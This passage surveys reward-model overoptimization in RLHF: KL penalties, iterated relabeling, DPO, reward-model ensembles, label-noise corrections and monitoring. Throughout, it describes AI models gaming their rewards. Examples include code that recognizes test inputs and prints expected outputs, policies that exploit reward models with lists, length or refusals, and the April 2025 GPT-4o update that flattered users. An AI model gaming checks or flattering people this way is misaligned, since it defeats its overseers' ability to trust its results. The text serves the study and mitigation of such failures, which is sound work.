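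The KL penalty can become large on long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 500 nats over a 10,000-token solution. Even with a coefficient of 0.001, this subtracts 0.5 from the reward, when a correct answer earns 1. A model that learns to check its work or try a second approach has to write text that the starting model rarely wrote, and the penalty discourages this whether or not it leads to a correct answer.

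The penalty also has less to protect against when a checking program replaces the learned reward model. A reward of 0 or 1 can't be heavy-tailed, and exploiting a flaw in the program earns no more than solving the problem honestly.

Even without the penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows changes to the policy, and training on the policy's own responses tends to keep it close to the original model. Neither effect depends on whether the accepted answers are correct.

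Dropping the penalty can matter if the checker has a flaw. In a coding task, for example, a program might pass the tests either by solving the problem or by recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Both earn the full reward, so without a penalty any mixture of the two is optimal, and the result depends on which one training happens to reinforce. With a penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so real solutions and exploits keep their original proportions.

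The table applies this formula to an easy task and a hard one, with a KL coefficient of 0.1:

| | Starting model | Best policy under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task: honest solution | 20% | 99.5% |
| Easy task: exploit | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hard task: honest solution | 0.001% | 1% |
| Hard task: exploit | 0.1% | 95% |

The penalty preserves the starting model's ratio of exploits to honest solutions. This keeps the exploit rare on the easy task, but on the hard task the starting model produces the exploit a hundred times as often as an honest solution. A much larger penalty coefficient would suppress the exploit, but it would also stop the policy from learning to solve the easy task.

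*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes this problem in general. Swapping which solution is honest and which is the exploit would not change training if the starting probabilities and the checker's verdicts stayed the same. The penalty therefore limits how much the policy changes but does not determine the direction.

Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model caps how often a policy can exploit the reward model, but the cap depends on how often the starting model already does so. If the starting model exploits the reward model in 1% of its responses, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can do so in at most about 8%, and a policy within 1 nat in up to 36%. If the starting model does so in 30% of its responses, a policy within 0.1 nats could do so in about half.

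## Relabeling between rounds since 2022

Batched labeling lets developers replace the reward model between training runs. Anthropic and Meta both collected labels about once a week to train new reward models while building early chatbots. Later simulations measured how much several rounds help.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold written conversations with their models. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and chose one. The comparisons came from three sources:

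| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The researchers began the weekly updates because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of labeled responses of that quality. A policy is trained to write high-scoring responses, so labeling its output supplies the missing data. Each round, they trained new reward models on the old and new labels together, then trained a new policy from the starting model instead of continuing with the last one. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

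Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with weekly data to earlier ones, but the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these differences, the researchers trained two more policies for helpfulness with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses and the other on 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sources.

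This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the 2019 summarization results, where Ziegler and colleagues thought the labelers' judgments were unreliable and one policy mostly copied its input. However, a third of the mixture came from picking the best of several responses, which requires no reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of labeling RLHF policies. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant.

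Later labels were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the starting model's responses, 70% of those involving best-of-several responses, and 67% of those involving responses from RLHF policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart. Even with weekly updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward model's predictions, which the researchers attribute in significant part to distribution shift.

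The weekly data contained no harmlessness comparisons, so it could not have corrected the habit of recommending therapy to mildly displeased users. More harmlessness labels of the same kind might not have helped much either. Crowdworkers were trying to provoke bad behavior and were told to choose the more harmful response, which then became part of the conversation, so the data had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request after the first turn. A policy could score well by refusing to answer. The researchers planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead, which would change the instructions but not the frequency of labeling.

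Crowdworkers also often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Asking the same people about newer policies would have repeated that mistake.

### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta's report on its open-weight chat model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes relabeling on a much larger scale. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two responses and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, over 20 times as many as the 2020 summarization project.

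Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model, V1 to V5. Before training each new version, it had annotators compare responses from the latest versions. It did this because the model's responses changed as it improved, and Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on the new responses.

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model chose the best, and the model then trained on that answer as if a person had written it. Later training added PPO with a KL penalty, using a coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Meta used the penalty alongside regular relabeling because it found the penalty useful for keeping training stable and reducing exploitation of the reward model.

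Training only on recent data caused a different problem. V3 learned only from V2's samples and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions. McKinney and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated runner. Their reward model was less useful for training a new agent when the labels covered only good running.

Like Bai and colleagues, Meta checked for overoptimization with a second reward model, this one trained on a variety of public preference data. The two models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this. Testing that idea would require training the same chat model for as long against a fixed reward model.

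When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT, its own reward models favored Llama 2 by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. Mild overoptimization could explain this difference, but so could a bias in GPT-4 toward ChatGPT's style.

### Four rounds with simulated labels

To measure true quality throughout several rounds, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced people with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. Its scores served as the gold reward, as in the single-round experiments by Gao and colleagues. Each round had four steps:

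1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model chooses the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters trains on these labels, usually together with older ones.
4. A policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 PPO steps.

The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

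In the first round, the gold score collapsed and eventually fell below zero once policies moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores at the same distances. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. Gains leveled off after three rounds for most methods, and slight overoptimization remained after four.

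The KL coefficient was 0.0001, which subtracts 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 200 nats. Unlike the 2019 experiment, this one therefore comes close to testing relabeling without a KL penalty. However, the simulated labels always agreed with the gold reward, so labeling mistakes could not limit the benefit of relabeling.

Some of the improvement came from having more labels. Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, 1,000 sampled from all rounds, or every comparison collected so far. Using every comparison, which meant 4,000 by the fourth round, worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the supervised model. But policies also avoided the collapse when their reward model used only the newest 1,000. Those reward models had no more labels than the first-round ones, so that improvement has to come from labeling newer responses.

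A thousand comparisons is a very small starting set. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained needed more than that to do much better than chance. A project that starts with 50,000 careful labels may gain less from another round.

The researchers also tried combining reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With 70 million parameters, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score had both come close by the fourth round to the results from pooling all the labels. Both methods require running several reward models during policy training, which takes more memory and time.

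Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because training favors them. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the gold and learned scores to a common mean and spread, and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions became more alike as the policy's responses came to resemble the labeled ones, then grew apart as the policy moved further away. They grew apart fastest in the first round. Relabeling thus extended the range in which the reward model was reliable but did not make it unlimited.

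Wolf and colleagues define a reward model that needs no further correction as one that would come out the same if developers trained a policy against it, labeled the new responses and retrained it. A known theorem guarantees that repeated rounds make steady progress toward such a model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally doesn't satisfy this condition.

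In the earlier example with an ordinary response, a better one and a rare piece of nonsense, raising the nonsense's score from 7 to 9 at a KL coefficient of 0.5 increases its share of the best policy's responses from 9% to 84%. A modest error in the next reward model can therefore shift the policy toward kinds of responses that nobody has labeled.

### Starting over or continuing

After retraining the reward model, developers can restart from the supervised model or continue training the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues tested both, along with a compromise that averages the parameters of the policy before and after the previous round.

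Restarting the policy each round was the most robust method. Restarted policies improved in every round when trained on the same mix of old and new labels as the others. Policies that continued without parameter averaging overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging parameters also led to steady improvement, but its results after four rounds were worse than those from restarting, and it did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

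Wolf and colleagues suggest that continued policies had trouble recovering because long training had reduced the variety of their responses. Restarting restores that variety but discards the previous round's progress and limits how much the policy can improve.

Whether a policy was restarted between rounds also affected its KL penalty. Restarted policies always had the supervised model as their reference, while the others used the policy that began the round, so their reference changed each round.

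The formula for the best policy shows why this matters. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward models' scores in successive rounds and ρ is the supervised model, perfect training for k rounds would give

fixed reference: πₖ(y) is proportional to ρ(y) × exp(rₖ(y)/β)

moving reference: πₖ(y) is proportional to ρ(y) × exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + rₖ(y))/β)

When the KL penalty uses a fixed reference policy, only the newest reward model's scores affect the final policy. If the reference is instead updated to the latest policy after each round, the scores from every round add up, including those that relabeling has since corrected. If the scores never changed, k rounds with an updated reference would have the same effect as one round with the KL coefficient β divided by k.

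Suppose the first reward model gives a nonsense response a score of 10 and an ordinary response a score of 1. People reject the nonsense, and the second reward model gives both a score of 1. With a fixed reference and a β of 1, the best second-round policy produces the nonsense and the ordinary response in the same ratio as the supervised model. The ratio of nonsense to ordinary responses is still about 8,100 times as high if the reference moves. The second reward model would have to score the nonsense 9 points below the ordinary response to cancel the first model's mistake.

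The moving reference probably had little effect in this experiment because the penalty was weak. The main difference was the parameters each round started from. Wolf and colleagues did not test continuing from the latest policy while keeping the supervised model as the reference, which would have separated the two effects.

### Fresh responses for DPO

Restarting PPO every round takes a lot of computing. DPO trains directly on labeled pairs instead, by turning the best-policy formula around. If a policy π is the best one for some reward r, then

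r(y) = β × log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + β × log Z

where Z is the same for every response to the prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z, because only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))]))

DPO adjusts the policy until these predicted probabilities fit the labels. With a β of 0.1, doubling A's probability and halving B's relative to the reference policy gives a predicted 53.5% chance that people choose A. Raising that to 73% requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to be about 22,000 times what it was under the reference policy.

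In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried DPO with fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current policy generated several responses to each prompt. They paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, then trained the policy with DPO on the pairs collected so far. The table compares the result with the supervised model and with DPO on a fixed dataset.

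| Benchmark | Supervised model | DPO, fixed data | DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| MT-Bench (chat) | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard (chat) | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

The iterated version was better on all three chat benchmarks and about the same on the other two. The chat scores warrant some caution, because changing the AlpacaEval configuration alone raised the final model's score from 31.3 to 37.2. The researchers could also train a model that scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval but did significantly worse on academic tests.

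Dong and colleagues considered human feedback too expensive for an open-source project, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it instead of people to label the new responses. The reward model stayed fixed for all three rounds, so their method is "online" only in its use of fresh responses and collects no new information about what people want.

New responses can still help even if humans don't label them, as Song and colleagues also found with DPO. Dong and colleagues conjecture that labels from a reward model help because reward models generalize better than policies.

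However, a fixed labeler can't correct its own biases. The reward model's scores correlated slightly with response length, averaging 0.06 across prompts, compared with 0.19 for another public reward model. Even so, the trained policy's responses became significantly longer than the supervised model's, so the researchers tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward.

Wolf and colleagues also used a model as the labeler, but it was about 100 times as large as the reward models trained on its labels, and the experiment treated those labels as the ground truth. Every round therefore gave the reward models new and correct information. An AI labeler in a real project falls somewhere between these cases. Its labels can correct the reward model's errors, except those the labeler also makes.

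Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy and kept the supervised model as the fixed reference. They saw no loss in performance compared with restarting, and training took half as long. This seems to conflict with the results of Wolf and colleagues, but Dong and colleagues used a much higher KL coefficient (0.1 instead of 0.0001) and a much larger reward model (8 billion parameters instead of 70 million). Also, a policy that hasn't collapsed in the first round doesn't need to recover in the second.

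### How many rounds, and which comparisons?

A theorem by Xiong and colleagues (2023), which Dong and colleagues summarize, gives some theoretical support for working in batches. It applies to a policy with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference and a reward that depends on d features of a response. If each round deliberately includes responses whose scores are uncertain, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to d. Halving the acceptable error requires about four times as many labels per round, but not more rounds. People therefore don't have to label continuously, at least in this setting. The theorem doesn't provide a practical number of rounds for a language model, because nobody knows what value of d to use.

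New labels can also be nearly useless if people compare the wrong responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* demonstrates this with three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An algorithm that favors uncertain responses may keep sampling the two bad ones because their value relative to the good one is uncertain. If both responses in each pair come from its current policy, most comparisons will be between the two bad ones, so that uncertainty will remain. With a maximum reward of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the paper's formula gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays poor for about 11,000 comparisons.

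Comparing each new response with one from the original reference policy can also fail. If the reference policy usually gives poor responses, the new response almost always wins, so the comparison provides little information about which of several good responses is best. The paper proposes pairing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Its guarantees apply only to a simplified problem with a fixed set of possible responses and no prompts.

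Meta used a similar pairing for Llama 2. Annotators compared the new model with the previous one, which let Meta check for regressions without running a separate evaluation and made the responses more varied. Bai and colleagues likewise gave crowdworkers several policies at a time.

Collecting labels only once is still common in published work. In September 2025, "Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback" described most existing RLHF implementations as using a fixed preference dataset. Commercial projects may relabel more often. Lambert's example of a data contract has weekly deliveries, similar to the schedules at Anthropic and Meta.

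### Judges that keep learning during training

Like the 2017 Atari system, some recent systems update the judge while the policy is still training, but they do so without asking people for labels. One is Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. K2 judges its own responses against written criteria on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a research report. Moonshot trains the judge on K2's latest responses to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and competitive programming. According to Moonshot, these continuous updates keep the judge accurate on the newest policy's responses.

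The checks provide the outside information that the frozen labeler in Dong and colleagues' project lacked. If the judge scores a wrong proof above a right one, the program can detect the mistake without a six-hour wait for an annotator. But the checks apply only to some tasks. A judge that has learned to detect wrong answers in mathematics may also be better at detecting false claims in a report, but mathematics problems are unlikely to reveal whether it scores answers too highly for a confident tone or unnecessary length.

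Stale feedback is also a problem for agents that act over many steps. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) proposes a critic that evolves with the agent and gives it written advice. The critic receives the task, several rounds of the agent's actions and the official final score, with instructions to base its advice strictly on the official scoring and offer one or two suggestions without praise. This keeps the critic from applying a different standard, but if the official scoring rewards a trick, the advice could encourage it too.

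### Fresh feedback that made ChatGPT worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behavior to fresh feedback from users.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found such data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

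A signal can be useful at one weight and harmful at another. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If user feedback has a weight of 20% and the primary signal has the rest, the honest response leads by 0.5 points. If user feedback has a weight of 50%, the flattering one leads by 0.25 points.

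This failure differed from the Atari agents' collapse against a frozen reward model. The feedback came from people using the product, so it was about as close to real use as feedback can be, but a click measures only whether a user liked a response at that moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the incident, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

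The account doesn't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data. The same update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. It also had evidence that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but not that it generally did.

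OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users also went well, but they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model trained to please users could be expected to do well on them. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when the labelers who had taught the policy to copy also judged its summaries. Some expert testers thought the OpenAI model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update.

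OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the model's behavior had led the company to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

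## Safeguards from the early work that language-model training dropped or revived

In their 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues relied mainly on new labels to keep agents from exploiting the reward model. They also used smaller safeguards: they averaged several reward models, asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed, and allowed for careless answers. On the standard games and robot tasks, they could also check agents against the true reward. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used none of these safeguards when they trained language models on human labels, but researchers have since revived some of them.

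### Three reward models, then one

The 2017 agents trained on the average score from three reward models. Each model learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, and the system rescaled each model's scores before averaging them. If only one model overrated a behavior, the agent received a third of the undeserved reward.

Christiano and colleagues write that early experiments showed that averaging an ensemble of reward models was helpful. Comparing two of their ablations isolates the effect of averaging, because both chose questions for people at random, but one kept the ensemble and the other used a single model. The paper plots both results but doesn't discuss the difference.

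Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single model in 2018 because the ensemble had not helped them choose questions and had slowed reward-model updates. They don't report testing whether averaging made the reward harder to exploit. The frozen reward models that failed in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were all single networks, so an ensemble might have done better.

The main language-model systems also used one reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried up to 10 random seeds before choosing theirs, so they had already trained enough models for an ensemble. But using an ensemble means keeping every member in memory and scoring every response with each one. This takes few computing resources for small Atari networks but many for models with billions of parameters.

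### Ensembles return in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the gold reward. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

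They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

score = average − λ × variance

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example with λ at 0.5 shows how the methods differ:

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
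| Nonsense that one model overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Nonsense that all five overrate | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Averaging still ranks the first piece of nonsense above the good response, while the two cautious methods rank it below. No method detects an error that all five models share.

Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over that of single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious methods did not overoptimize, but averaging did when labels were noisy.

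Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the policy's gold score. In this experiment, the ensemble therefore allowed a KL penalty 20 times weaker, but still needed one.

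The experiment treated the gold reward model's scores as true quality, so any bias the model had learned from its human preference training data didn't count as an error. The added labeling mistakes were random. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion.

### Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

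Most reward models for text begin as copies of a pretrained language model. Training on labels determines how each copy scores responses like the labeled ones, but its scores on unfamiliar responses depend heavily on which responses the pretrained model already represents as similar. Five copies of one model start with the same representations, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The 2017 reward models shared a pool of labels but started from random parameters, so they lacked this common starting point.

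Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected this problem. They measured whether disagreement within an ensemble predicted its errors, using another reward model as the source of correct answers. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suggested pretraining several language models separately.

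Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

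The researchers then built ensembles of five, either from one pretrained model or from all five. The table shows how often responses chosen by the largest reward models beat the supervised model's summaries of Reddit posts, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
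| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately also helped in reinforcement learning. The larger model's scores often fell during training against single reward models, and in many cases against ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, the scores fell only with members of the smallest size.

Even these ensembles missed some exploits. A chatbot trained to be helpful came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the labeled responses and were equally common among the ones people preferred and rejected. The policy trained on Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

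Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well when two options are close, but often underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move a policy to responses that every ensemble member overrates for the same reason. Even the separately pretrained models were far from independent, because they had the same architecture, similar pretraining text and the same preference labels.

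Choosing the lowest score can also fail because comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member scores every response to a prompt 20 points below the others, its score is always the lowest and the others have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to reward-model training that pushed the two scores in each labeled pair to sum to about zero.

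Ensembles that use less compute may lose some of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three final layers, each producing its own score. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this reached about the same gold score as three separate models. But the three layers share nearly all of the network, so their scores should have even more errors in common than those of separate copies. The gold score came from a larger model in the same family, which might make some of the same errors.

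More recent work has tried other ways to make reward models cautious. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from successive labeling rounds, so the members had learned from different policies' responses. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, also from 2025, instead lowers a single reward model's scores for unfamiliar responses. Researchers have rediscovered the 2017 ensemble and improved on its simple averaging, but errors shared by ensemble members remain a serious limit.

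### Asking people where the models disagree

The 2017 system also used its ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. It drew ten times as many pairs as people would see, and each reward model in the ensemble predicted the winner of each pair. People then compared the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

A prediction of 50% can mean that two clips are equally good or that the model doesn't know which is better. A label is more useful in the second case, which disagreement among models is supposed to identify. Christiano and colleagues called their use of this disagreement a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving summarize the 2017 results as an improvement on about three-quarters of tasks.

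The method has not worked as well since. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice. Gleave and Irving tried the method on a 2020 dataset of human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and kept the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096. Neither disagreement nor two other selection rules significantly beat random choice. Poor uncertainty estimates probably explain much of this, though the method might also do better with new pairs than it did with existing ones.

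Disagreement between reward models is also an unreliable way to find exploits. If only one model overrates a trick, people will see clips of it sooner than if clips were chosen at random. If all the models overrate it, people may see it less often, even after it has become common.

Disagreement-based queries have returned in exploration methods for language models, which use uncertainty to decide which responses the policy should generate as well as which ones people should compare. The theory described earlier shows that this can reduce the number of labeling rounds, but a badly designed version can use thousands of comparisons on two bad responses. The theory is better than it was in the early work, but the experiments on reward models for text don't yet show a benefit.

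### Allowing for careless answers

People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such mistakes as nearly impossible when the gap in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, and Ibarz and colleagues kept the same correction:

corrected probability = 0.9 × predicted probability + 0.05

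If the reward model scores one clip 8 points above another and the labeler picks the worse one by mistake, training without the correction pushes the two scores toward each other with nearly the maximum possible strength. The correction makes this push about 170 times weaker, so a single mistaken label has little effect on the reward model.

The assumed error rate was reasonable for Atari. Half of random answers are right by chance, so if 10% of answers are random, 5% are wrong, which is at the low end of the human annotators' error rate in 2018. Neither paper reports an experiment without the correction, so its benefit is unknown.

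Ziegler and colleagues left out the early work's allowance for random answers in 2019, although their labelers disagreed much more often than the earlier ones. Part of that disagreement needs no correction, because the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for people splitting when two responses are about equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues also give the formula without the allowance, as do Wolf and colleagues.

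Training on each label only once may have partly replaced the correction. In 2018, the reward model trained after every round on 100,000 comparisons sampled from at most a few thousand labels, so it repeated each label many times and could memorize mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass through their labels to avoid overfitting. But Coste and colleagues made five passes, even with a quarter of the labels flipped.

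Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between scores. If one response is always better but a quarter of the labels are wrong, it wins 75% of comparisons, and the best-fitting gap is only 1.1 points. Allowing for random answers when fitting the scores could recover a larger gap, but it wouldn't help when labelers agree on a bad rule, such as preferring copied text. Language-model training has mostly dropped this allowance, though it probably matters less than the other safeguards.

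### Training without a game score

The Atari researchers hid the game score from the agent but could still see it. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the score next to the predicted reward for agents trained on frozen reward models. When the predicted reward rose while the score fell, the agent was exploiting the reward model. This check required no extra work and covered the whole training run.

The score also helped the researchers find out why an agent failed. They listed four possible causes: the reward model doesn't fit the labels, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, people make labeling mistakes, or people want something different from what the game's designers wanted. Using programs to label clips by the true score ruled out the last two. Adding errors to those labels at a known rate then showed how much damage mistakes alone could do.

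Writing summaries or chatting with a model doesn't produce a running score. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers compare the current policy with the original model during training, but the same labelers supplied the reward. The researchers also regularly judged outputs themselves, but they were uneasy about publishing their own ratings and reported only their checks of factual accuracy.

Developers can buy new judgments from other people, but rarely often enough to track a whole training run. In simulations, a gold reward model can replace those judgments. Wolf and colleagues compared learned and gold scores on 2,000 unseen prompts after every 300 training steps. Real projects have no gold model, and developers who had a better reward model would probably train on it.

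A second reward model is a practical substitute, and both Anthropic and Meta used one to look for overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Anthropic's two models had the same pretraining data, which may have hidden some of the exploitation. Their own results support the warning. They found more exploitation when they judged policies with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, than with a reward model trained on the same preferences.

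Disagreement within an ensemble could also serve as a warning. When Coste and colleagues optimized policies against the average of five reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. Tracking this variance requires no new labels, but it can't reveal errors that all the models share.

Simple statistics can catch some of those. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the length of responses and the share containing lists, and compared them with the labeled data. A rise in that share from 8% to 50% is easy to see, but only if someone counts lists. Together these substitutes cover part of what the game score provided, but none continuously and independently measures whether the policy is doing what people want.

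### Letting any labeler stop the run

After a bug in 2019 trained a policy to write sexually explicit text, Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeler halt training. A labeler can notice that every response has become obscene without understanding the code or knowing what kind of failure to expect.

The comparisons make labelers pick a winner even when all four responses are unacceptable, so a halt button would complement them. It wouldn't have stopped the copied summaries, because the labelers liked those.

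The proposal depends on people seeing the policy's responses during training. With batched labeling, people normally see the responses only after a run has ended, so a labeler can keep a problem from recurring in the next run but can't stop the run where it appeared. The 2020 labelers could raise concerns in a chat room and during office hours, which partly replaced the proposed button.

If any project ever gave labelers the right to halt training, that right was lost when labeling moved to batches. Developers could give the same power to people who test a model before release. A single expert tester who had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could then have paused its release while someone investigated. OpenAI later committed to block releases over behavioral problems, but the company still makes that decision.
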